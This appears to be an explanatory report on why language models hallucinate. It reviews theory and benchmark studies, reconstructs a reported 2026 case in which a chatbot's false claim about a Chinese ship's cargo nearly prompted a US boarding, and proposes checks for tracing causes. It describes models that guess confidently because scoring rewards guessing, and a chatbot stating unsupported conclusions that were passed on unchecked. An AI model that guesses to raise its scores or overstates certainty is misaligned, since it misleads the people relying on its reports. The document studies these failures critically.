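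Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of this result. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts such as an actor, a director and a year. They varied how often facts repeated to control the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Under the rule of thumb alone, the final rate would have been 100%. It was lower because the models also became less calibrated as more facts appeared only once, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

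If miscalibration lowers the bound, adding some deliberately might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tried this on small language models trained on invented biographies. Late in training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made one model, T5-Small, overconfident about those examples. Its false output fell by roughly 40% and its accuracy on direct questions held steady. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased false output, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. The experiments support the general relationship between rare facts, calibration and false output, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a large commercial model. Two of the researchers who proved the theorem reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

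Later theoretical work has built on the result. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often. It strengthens the first claim and adds new lower bounds on the hallucination rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the original result, but notes that estimating a hallucination rate from training data requires a well-calibrated model.

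The single-appearance result doesn't explain invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so the predicted minimum error rate for them is low. Yet chatbots have often made up citations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a high error rate doesn't contradict a low minimum, and suggest that neural networks may be bad at storing exact titles. That is plausible, but it means this common failure needs a different explanation from errors about birthdays.

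### When guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

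"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful response, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

The alternative is to deduct L points for a wrong answer. If c is the chance that an answer is right, guessing scores c − (1 − c)L on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is better only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose a model is asked to name the buyer of the pumps, and its best guess has a 60% chance of being right. It should guess if the deduction is zero or one point, but not if it is three.

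| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | Guessing beats "I don't know" when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

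Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how AI researchers apply them in two ways, by stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and by adding penalties to the mainstream benchmarks. They doubt that more specialised hallucination tests would help much, since a model that abstains would still score worse on all the other benchmarks.

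The 2026 paper illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would average −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. Both would do worse than a model that never answered, which would score 0.

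Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple safeguard on four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

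That experiment is better evidence for penalizing errors than for announcing the penalty. Models also scored higher with the safeguard than without it when the researchers applied the one-point penalty without mentioning it in the question. Announcing the penalty did help models that lacked the safeguard, and GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with announced penalties of three or nine points, all four of those models still guessed too often and scored below zero.

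### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives cannot solve the problem, because hallucination comes from the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. A transformer continues patterns in text and has no access to the world, so in their view it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing something. It can learn to write "I don't know", but only as another pattern, produced when a question resembles others that had that answer. When it has little training data on a subject, it fills the gap with text that fits the patterns it has learned.

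Their evidence comes from tests of a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. They report that prompting and further training without the checker did not achieve this.

Part of this objection attributes views to Kalai and colleagues that they don't hold. The first half of their paper derives errors from pretraining itself, so they do not blame incentives alone. They also agree that a database can prevent hallucination. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a question-and-answer database with a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The Oracle's perfect score is also close to guaranteed by its design, because an answer passes only if it matches the reference. The score shows that a checker works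 where a complete and correct reference exists, but the Oracle would also pass a smuggler's false manifest if that manifest were in the database.

The SimpleQA results are harder to reconcile with the claim that a model has no usable sign of its own ignorance. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, it answered 37% of the questions and got 43% of those answers right. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything and got 22% right. If it had abstained at random, the share of correct answers would have stayed near 22%. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the model's choice of when to abstain is still only a learned pattern. For someone deciding whether to rely on the answers, it matters more that the pattern coincides with the model's errors reasonably often.

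They have better grounds for doubting that incentives are enough. The four models kept guessing under heavy penalties, which is consistent with that doubt, although the penalties were only described in a prompt and not applied in training. *I-CALM* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged but uses a more elaborate prompt, which asks for the model's confidence, states the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and adds instructions about humility and truthfulness.

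Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say it is not, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a system that abstains on every input is useless, even though it never hallucinates. A cargo screener that replied "unknown" for every ship, for example, would make no false accusations but would not help anyone. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many inputs a system can guarantee to answer while still avoiding hallucination.

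Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed test, which states a confidence threshold, is unlike ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be before it answers. Their scoring also has only three outcomes: correct, incorrect and abstained. It therefore has no category for a hedged answer such as "possibly a weapons link". Unless someone sets different penalties, it penalizes a wrong birthday as much as a wrong elevator capacity limit.

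### What follows for the label

The theorem doesn't restrict what goes into E. If V contains the true descriptions of a ship's cargo and E the false ones, then E includes both a language model's mislabeling of a crate of water pumps as "weapons-related" and its invention of a weapons institute as the buyer. The proof treats both errors the same way. It doesn't use confidence, invention or a missing source, which most definitions of hallucination rely on.

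However, the main bound is weak when a model has to choose from a short list. With three cargo categories, one right and two wrong, |V|/|E| is 1/2, so an err_iiv of 0.25 gives a minimum error rate of zero. For questions with exactly one correct answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result, err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt, where C is the number of choices and opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any model of a given design could achieve at any threshold. If opt is 0.15 for the three categories, the model must misclassify at least 20% of the cargo.

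So there is a good case for calling hallucination a kind of error that isn't statistically distinct from other errors. In a talk about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala went further and used "hallucinations" for all invalid outputs, which would make the word a synonym for "error".

Hallucinations may need different remedies even if we treat them all as errors. Because E can contain anything, a theorem about E cannot show that its members have the same cause. Kalai and colleagues list several causes, including missing facts, a model poorly suited to the task, false training data, unfamiliar questions and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. A wrong answer about a stranger's birthday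 needs a different remedy, such as adding the birthday to the training data, because spelling words out doesn't supply missing facts.

The argument about guessing does identify a narrower group of errors, those in which a system answered when it should have abstained. This group includes many hallucinations, but also some misclassifications. A classifier has to guess on uncertain items unless it has a "reject option", which passes them to a person. Engineers have long built classifiers with this option.

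The bound also covers only base models, whereas the systems people use have had further training and often search for documents. Kalai and colleagues argue that their point about scoring still applies to these systems, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. But nobody can use the theorem to work out how often a particular intelligence tool will be wrong.

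Input errors fit the framework badly because it classifies answers using only the prompt and the response, which the 2025 paper lists as a limitation. Two ships could carry manifests with the same line, "industrial pumps, 40 crates", one accurate and one falsified by a smuggler. If a model reads each manifest and answers "pumps", the prompt and response are the same in both cases. Under the theorem, both answers are therefore valid or both are errors, although only one is true.

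## Reconstructing a failure: the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo

To explain why one particular statement was false, an investigator has to put the events in order and separate what is known from what is assumed. A theorem about error rates cannot provide that explanation. The cargo report of spring 2026 is difficult to reconstruct because almost all public information about it traces back to one news story with anonymous sources.

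### What CNN's sources described

Lillis and Cohen published that story on 18 September 2026, months after the event, citing four people familiar with it. Other outlets soon retold the story. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) is one of the fullest summaries, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces several paragraphs of CNN's text.

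During the US war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Ynet, the intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii. The chatbot combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and generated the conclusion that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

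The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military after the analyst shared it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

The military started planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot to help produce it and that the chatbot had "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying". They called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage.

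Some parts of this account have more support than others. In the text that Slashdot reproduces, two sources described the preparations to board, and one of them and another person described the planes. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Some retellings blurred these differences. Ynet attributes the details about the boarding party and the planes to all four sources, and the subheading of *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) attributes the remark about a war to "insiders".

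### What officials confirmed and what remains unknown

The commands involved did not confirm the story to reporters. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, whose area covers the Middle East, also did not immediately respond, according to the news agency text in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Without confirming or denying the story, a Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports, alleged operational planning, or ongoing military assessments".

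The later articles do not independently confirm it either, because they rely on CNN's account of what happened.

The biggest gap is the ship's cargo, which CNN could not identify. The Straits Times notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound. Without these details, the source's phrase "entirely false" is hard to interpret. Officials may have learned what was on board and know that the claim was false, or they may have gone back to the evidence and found that it did not support the claim, which could still be true.

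It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government system. The classified material suggests a government system, because Ynet reports that the signals intelligence was stored in government databases, which a public chatbot should not be able to reach. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also aimed to give staff leading AI models "at all classification levels", according to a memo cited by CNN and quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. But this is only an inference, because the analyst could have broken the rules and pasted classified text into a commercial chatbot.

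Ornedo quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, whether the chatbot was internal or commercial may have had little effect on how likely it was to make something up. The distinction matters more for an investigation, because it determines what data the chatbot could search and who holds its records.

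The accounts also differ on what the analyst gave the chatbot. In Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. According to Ornedo, the analyst asked about intelligence reporting on the manifest, and according to Ynet, the analyst entered intelligence about it. The chatbot could have misread a line of the manifest only if it received the manifest itself, rather than another analyst's two-sentence description of it.

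The false claim also varies between news reports. CNN's wording was "components of a nuclear weapons program", which could include a pump or a machine tool on its way to a factory. The Maritime Executive wrote "nuclear weapons components", which sounds like parts of a bomb. The subheading of TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says "nuclear weapons materials", which many readers will take to mean uranium or plutonium. An investigator starting from TechSpot's wording would look for a different mistake from one starting from CNN's.

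The public account also doesn't explain what made officials re-examine the report or what they compared it with. Ynet and Schuler both describe the report's formatting and then its circulation, without mentioning anyone who reviewed it in between.

### The labels in the press

Reporters working from the same CNN story described the failure differently. Headlines in the trade press used "AI Error" and "AI Mistake", while TechSpot's used "AI hallucination". Campbell's (2026) headline, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, named no type of error and made AI the subject of the sentence. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in China's state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) wrote that the chatbot "misidentified the material aboard". Feng also quoted the technology site Ars Technica, which had called the case an example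 of "a hallucinating AI".

| Source | Words used | Cause implied | Who or what appears responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lillis and Cohen, headline | "false intelligence report" | None | The US military, for "using AI" |
| Schuler, headline | "AI Error" | Some fault in the AI system | The AI system |
| The Maritime Executive, headline | "AI Mistake" | Some fault in the AI system | The AI system |
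| The Maritime Executive, text | "hallucination", "made up a conclusion" | Invention | The AI system, then the analyst who missed it |
| TechSpot, headline | "AI hallucination" | Invention | The AI system |
| Raw Story, headline | "inventing" | Invention | The chatbot |
| Raw Story, summary | "bad guess" | Answering without enough information | The chatbot |
| The Straits Times, summary | "An analyst had mistakenly identified the material" | Human misjudgement | The analyst |
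| Slashdot, headline | "Fake AI Intelligence" | Fabrication, perhaps deliberate | Unclear |
| Campbell, headline | "AI almost led the US military" | None | AI in general |
| Feng, text | "misidentified the material" | None beyond a wrong identification | The chatbot |

"Error" and "mistake" are broad terms, but adding "AI" narrows them to faults in the AI system. If the chatbot accurately repeated a false document, calling the false report an "AI error" would lead people to look for the fault in the chatbot instead of the document.

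The Straits Times contradicts itself by blaming the analyst in the summary attached to its page but reporting in the article that an AI chatbot the analyst used had misidentified the material. Someone who saw only the summary in a search result would not learn that a chatbot had made the identification.

The Jerusalem Post gives the analyst yet another role. CNN reported that officials dug into a report "put together by a special operations command analyst" and discovered the use of AI. The Jerusalem Post's version takes all its pieces from CNN's sentence but credits the discovery to the analyst who wrote the report. The AI system in the first section made much the same mistake when it mixed up two defendants.

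The word "hallucination" does not appear in CNN's headline or in the paragraphs that Slashdot reproduces, including those on the discovery of the error. TechSpot writes that US officials told CNN this was not the only time the military had run into "AI hallucinations", but this is a paraphrase, so the word could be the officials', CNN's or TechSpot's. The Maritime Executive, apparently summarising the same remarks, refers to "comparable errors". The published wording is therefore weak evidence that anyone with direct knowledge of the case had diagnosed a hallucination.

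### The senators' letter

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The senators asked that the relevant inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have unrestricted access to investigate the incidents and find out whether there had been other significant failures unknown to the public.

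The senators were more careful about causes than most of the headlines. They wrote that AI targeting platforms had repeatedly produced false outputs "based on outdated input data or outright hallucination". This wording distinguishes a system that correctly processes old information from one that produces a falsehood of its own. They linked outdated data to a reported strike in Minab, Iran, and attributed the reported operation against the ship to "potential AI-hallucination".

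"Potential" is the right qualifier because the senators relied on public reports and had no findings of their own. IANS points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Their letter is evidence that senior members of Congress took the story seriously, but it does not make hallucination a more likely explanation for the false cargo claim.

Their two categories also leave out many possible errors. A chatbot could have misread a table, or read everything correctly and drawn too strong a conclusion. In either case, it would have had current data and might not have invented anything. Some definitions of hallucination cover both errors, but many people reading "outright hallucination" will think of something made up from nothing.

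The senators also wrote in the letter that no intelligence product should go out with "AI-generated errors", particularly when it might prompt military action against a nuclear-armed adversary. That phrase covers misreadings and unsupported conclusions as well as inventions, but arguably not a chatbot's accurate summary of a false manifest.

No inspector general is widely reported to have replied to the letter. The Pentagon's only substantial public response to the story is still its refusal, before the senators wrote, to discuss specific intelligence reports.

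### Causes that fit the public account

The chatbot may have misread a line of the manifest, for instance by taking a goods code from the wrong row of a table or mistranslating the name of a machine. This explanation fits well with CNN's phrase "inaccurately identified the material", which concerns what the goods were. But it requires the chatbot to have received the manifest or a detailed extract from it, and the accounts disagree about whether it did.

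An unsupported inference would fit the reported mixing of sources. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which are used in both food packaging and uranium enrichment. An intercepted message might have named the buyer, and an old web page might have connected a company of that name with nuclear research. All three could be accurate without showing that the pumps were for a weapons programme. The chatbot would then have identified the material correctly and been wrong only about its purpose, but a source might well call this a misidentification too, because "components of a nuclear weapons program" partly describes purpose.

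The Maritime Executive and Raw Story favour invention, meaning that the chatbot added something that appeared in none of its sources. But both were interpreting CNN's account, and "inaccurately identified" doesn't necessarily mean invention. Invention is also the hardest of these causes to establish from outside, because proving it means checking everything the chatbot received for any mention of nuclear components.

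The error could also have come from a bad source. The manifest could have been wrong, a person on an intercepted call could have been mistaken or lying, or the system could have retrieved a genuine document about another ship. The way officials found the error is slight evidence against a false manifest. They examined the report more closely, and a manifest that listed nuclear components would have supported the report's claim. It is weaker evidence against the other bad sources, which officials could have exposed by reading the manifest.

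The analyst may also have asked a leading question, such as "Which items on this ship are for a nuclear weapons programme?", which assumes that there are some. Models often learn in training to answer every question, so a chatbot might pick the most suspicious item on the list when it should have answered "none". Nobody has published the analyst's question or explained why the analyst was interested in this ship. If the ship was already under suspicion, a leading question would have been natural. It could also have combined with another cause by pushing the chatbot towards an inference that the documents did not support.

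The error may also have involved the second use of AI. The chatbot may have first answered that some items "could be suitable" for nuclear work, and the doubt may have been lost when the analyst had AI format the report. As the first section described, language models that rewrite technical text raise its certainty more often than they lower it. The first answer is the more likely origin, because CNN's sources traced the error to a chatbot's identification of the cargo. But the public account doesn't include the wording of that answer, so the rewriting may still have made the error worse.

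The public evidence slightly favours a misreading or an unsupported inference. The sources described a wrong identification and a conclusion drawn from several kinds of material, not an invented document or a false manifest. The case for this reading is weak because it depends on a few phrases from people who may not have seen the chatbot's records.

The cause also affects whether the claim counts as a hallucination. Most of the definitions compared earlier would include a misreading of the manifest stated without hedging, but those that check a claim against its source would exclude a false intercept that was repeated accurately.

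None of these causes explains why the report went out unchecked. According to The Maritime Executive, the analyst did not notice that the conclusion was false. TechSpot says analysts reportedly face growing pressure to issue reports faster with AI. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. Under those conditions, a misread line would have gone through as easily as an invented one.

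### The records that would decide

An inspector general with access to the right records could probably settle most of these questions. Any organisation would need the same records after a failure of this kind.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with attachments, earlier messages and the system's standing instructions | Whether the chatbot received the manifest, and whether the question assumed a nuclear cargo |
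| The retrieved documents, with their dates and the exact passages that reached the model | Whether a source already contained the false claim, was out of date or concerned another ship |
| The first output, word for word | What the chatbot claimed, how certain it sounded and which sources it cited |
| The formatting prompt, every later draft and the analyst's own edits | Whether a person or a model removed a doubt or added a detail |
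| The approvals and the distribution list, with times | Who read the report before it circulated, what they checked and whether they knew about the AI |
| The notes from the late check | What raised suspicion, and what evidence contradicted the claim |
| The name, version and settings of each AI system | Who holds the logs, and which system to use in later tests |
| Independent evidence of the cargo | Whether the claim was false in fact or only lacked support |

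The simplest way to use these records is to trace the false sentence back from the finished report to where it first appeared. If the sentence is missing from the chatbot's first output, the error was introduced during formatting or editing. If it is in the first output, the investigator checks the retrieved documents and the prompt. Finding it there points to a bad source or a leading question. If it is in neither, the chatbot produced it, and the investigator has to work out whether the chatbot misread something, inferred too much or made the claim up.

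In this invented example, item 14 on the ship's manifest is "vacuum pumps". The chatbot's first answer was "Item 14 may be suitable for use in centrifuges". The formatting step changed this to "The vessel is carrying centrifuge components", meaning parts for the machines that enrich uranium, and the analyst approved that false certainty for the finished report. The manifest is accurate and the first answer is defensible, so the chatbot neither misread the line nor invented a cargo. Someone who had only the manifest and the finished report would probably have blamed the chatbot's first answer.

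The analyst has to take the first output from the original log, because asking the question again may produce a different answer, as happened when researchers repeatedly asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday. The analyst's memory is also unreliable. After weeks of hearing that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, even an honest person might easily forget a qualifier such as "may" in the output.

It is not publicly known whether the records still exist. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require its systems to be traceable, so someone should be able to reconstruct how an output was produced. But if the analyst used a commercial chatbot, the conversation may be on an outside company's servers or already deleted. A government system might have kept the conversation without recording which passages the search passed to the model.

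The last row of the table may be the hardest to fill. US forces never boarded the ship, so they did not inspect the cargo. Unless another government inspected it at a port, or the intelligence agencies had their own reliable source, investigators would have to rely on the shipping papers, which may also be wrong.

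## Testing the cause and choosing the remedy

An investigator who has the logs of a failure can narrow down its cause with five checks. The first compares the output with its sources, and the second compares those sources with the facts. The other three rerun the system, first with the same question, then with the question reworded, and finally with permission to answer "I don't know". This order saves work because the first two checks need no access to the model and are sometimes enough, while the last three are hard to interpret unless the investigator already has the right answer.

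### Running the checks on the pump line

Suppose a user asks a document-answering system, "What do the 40 crates hold?" and it answers, "Parts for a weapons programme." The manifest line, as before, reads "industrial pumps, 40 crates". The test results in this example are invented.

The investigator starts by splitting the answer into claims and looking for each one in the passages the model received. If a passage supports the claim, the model reported its source correctly, and the error came from the document or from the search that fetched it. If no passage supports it, the model misread something, inferred too much or made the claim up, or a later rewrite changed it. Here the system had received the manifest, a port record and a page from the manufacturer's website. None of them mentions weapons, so the claim has no support.

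The second check is still necessary because an unsupported claim can be true. The investigator looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the same paperwork, such as an inspection or a call to the buyer, and confirms that each document concerns the right ship. A source can fail this check because it was wrong from the start, is out of date or describes another ship. Here a manager at the waterworks confirms the order, and a port inspector opens two crates and finds pumps, so the manifest was right and the answer was false.

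If the output had matched a false manifest, the investigator could have stopped here, because running the model again would have produced the same false description from the same record.

For the third check, the investigator repeats the question several times in fresh sessions, with the same model version, settings and passages. If the answers differ, the original answer depended partly on the random choice of tokens. If they are all the same, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the answer may still be wrong, since a model that misreads a column may misread it every time. In the example, four of five repeats give "weapons parts" and one gives "industrial pumps".

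A correct answer on the second attempt is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant, those five passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work. The gap between them still suggests that a model that gets a failed prompt right on a rerun may fail again on another repeat or a close variant.

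The fourth check is to reword the question about ten times without changing its meaning or adding a hint. "What is in the 40 crates?" is acceptable, but "What ordinary goods do the crates hold?" gives away part of the answer. If some wording produces the right answer, the model could have reached it with the information it had. If none does, the information is probably missing or out of the model's reach. Replacing a leading question ("Which weapons parts do the crates hold?") with a neutral one is also worth trying, but as a separate test, because it changes the meaning.

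If the system has a search component, rewording the question can change which passages it retrieves. The investigator should therefore run the ten versions twice, once with the original passages and once with the search switched on. If the answers improve only in the second run, the search was at fault. In the example, three of the ten wordings give "industrial pumps" with the original passages, so the model could sometimes read the line correctly.

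Finally, the investigator adds a sentence such as "If the documents do not settle this, answer 'I don't know'." If the model now abstains, it was probably guessing before, which fits the argument that ordinary test scoring rewards guesses. If it still gives the false answer, its wording won't warn readers, and the operator needs a check outside the model. On the pump question, the added sentence changes nothing, and seven of the ten wordings still produce "weapons parts".

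These results suggest a misreading or a bad inference that depends on wording. A new database of ship records would not help, since the model already had the right line. A simpler experiment is to rerun the ten wordings, making the model copy out the manifest line each time before it describes the cargo.

### Where the rewording test comes from

Kim and colleagues proposed the rewording test because they suspected that researchers were grouping together errors that need different remedies. They audited all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% define hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as a departure from a source and 4% as a contradiction within a response. Only 23% treat detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty.

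The audit found that in 15% of the 91 papers, the researchers concluded that at least some errors needed outside knowledge or retraining. In most of these papers (11% of all 91), they had not tested whether a different wording would remove the error. These percentages count only papers that passed earlier filters on how they treat definitions and uncertainty. Without those filters, 48 papers carry the label "needs knowledge", and in 41 of them the researchers did not test rewording. The count of 41 overstates the neglect because it includes papers to which the question didn't apply.

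Kim and colleagues then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, who answered before learning about the new scheme. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model that lacks a piece of knowledge and one that misapplies knowledge it has. The sample is small, but it suggests that the researchers already accepted the distinction and rarely tested for it.

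The scheme applies to a question that a model has answered wrongly. The researchers put the question to the model again under many conditions, combining paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for how much chance enters the choice of tokens. The wrong answer then gets one of three labels:

- It is a semantic illusion if at least one condition produces the right answer. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah.
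- It is an expressed uncertainty if no condition produces the right answer but at least one produces an admission of doubt.
- It is a confabulation if every condition produces a confident wrong answer.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations under this scheme.

The main tests used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had no documents and had to answer from what they had learned in training. With about ten paraphrases, the labels mostly matched those from a full set of 30. (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was about 0.8.)

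One or two paraphrases would not have been enough. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases drew the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance of success, one would expose about one such error in eight, and ten would expose about three in four.

Each set of labels came in two versions, one with instructions that asked only for an answer and one with instructions that also invited the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain.

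| Share of wrong answers | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With the invitation | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The invitation turned most confabulations into admissions of doubt but left the share of semantic illusions almost unchanged. The fifth check is therefore good at detecting missing knowledge but poor at detecting when the model misapplies knowledge it has. The fall in confabulations from 0.36 to 0.04 overstates the effect, because a single "I don't know" under any condition is enough for a question to no longer count as a confabulation. It doesn't show that adding the invitation to a prompt would eliminate nine in ten confabulations.

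### Which errors the existing methods correct

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some change how the model generates its answer, some check the answer afterwards, and some bring in outside knowledge. All received only the original question, without the paraphrases or the labels.

Methods that use uncertainty estimates corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that add external knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than any other group. Even these methods did better on semantic illusions, which suggests that they often supplied some knowledge but not the missing fact.

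The detection results should concern anyone buying a "hallucination detector". Detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to answers labelled as expressed uncertainty (0.61, against 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions). A product could therefore score well by flagging questions on which the model would admit doubt if asked. Once the researchers invited the model to admit doubt, the same detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. Methods based on the model's internal activity found confabulations more often than methods based on its wording, as expected when the wording contains no hedge.

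One could object that the comparison is circular. If a confabulation is by definition an error that survives every change of prompt, methods that work through the prompt are bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that do no paraphrasing, including some that act directly on the model's internal states. This answers the charge of circularity, but confabulations may simply occur on harder questions, where any method would do worse. The explanation may not matter much to someone choosing a remedy, since the label predicts which methods will work either way.

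The study's numbers are not a reliable guide to how an intelligence tool will perform. Current commercial models are much larger than the two it tested, and those models answered trivia questions without documents or search, so they could not misread a manifest or run a bad search. The confabulation rate is also an upper limit, because a model that missed the right answer under all ten wordings of a question might give it under an eleventh.

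The test also works badly when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model picks at random among three cargo categories. The chance that it misses the right one ten times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, so the test would label nearly every blind guess a "semantic illusion". An investigator with a short list of answers should compare how often the right one comes up with the rate expected by chance.

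The labels overlap when the documents do not contain the answer. If someone asks what the pumps are for and no paper gives the end use, the reply "the documents do not include that" is correct but also expresses doubt. The investigator has to decide in advance to count it as correct.

Despite these limits, Kim and colleagues are right in their main practical advice, which is to try equivalent wordings before paying for external knowledge. Ten extra prompts cost almost nothing compared with building and maintaining a search system.

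### Causes and remedies

The table matches each cause with its typical signs, the remedy to try first and a plausible remedy that would probably fail.

| Cause | Signs in the checks | Try first | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated record | The output matches its source, but the source does not match the world | Correct or retire the record, and state when it stopped applying | Retrieving more from the same archive |
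| Wrong document retrieved | The source is accurate but concerns another ship, or the right passage never arrived | Repair the search, for example by matching ship identification numbers | Correcting the manifest |
| Misclassification | The item lands in the wrong category, usually on every repeat | Move the threshold, or retrain with labelled examples | Attaching documents that the classifier cannot use |
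| Misreading or unsupported inference | The right passage arrived, but it contradicts the claim or stops short of it | Check every claim against the line that is supposed to support it | Retrieving more documents |
| Missing knowledge | No passage contains the answer, and every wording fails | Supply the right document, or have the system abstain | Rewording the question |
| Sensitivity to wording | Some equivalent wordings give the right answer | Change the prompt, or compare several answers | Building a new search system |
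| Doubt lost in a rewrite | The first output is hedged, but the final text is not | Mark the AI-written text and attach the first output | Replacing the model that wrote the first output |

A failure can have several of these causes at once, so removing one may leave the output just as wrong. The investigator should change one thing at a time and repeat the checks after each change.

### Outdated records

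Outdated records show most clearly how a wrong label leads to a wrong fix. For example, the manifest still names the pumps' original buyer, a supplier to a weapons programme, so the system reports a weapons link. Someone at the agency calls this a hallucination. Retrieval is a common remedy for hallucination, so engineers connect the system to a larger archive of shipping papers. That archive contains the same manifest, so the system repeats the false claim and now cites a genuine document for it, making the claim look better supported than before.

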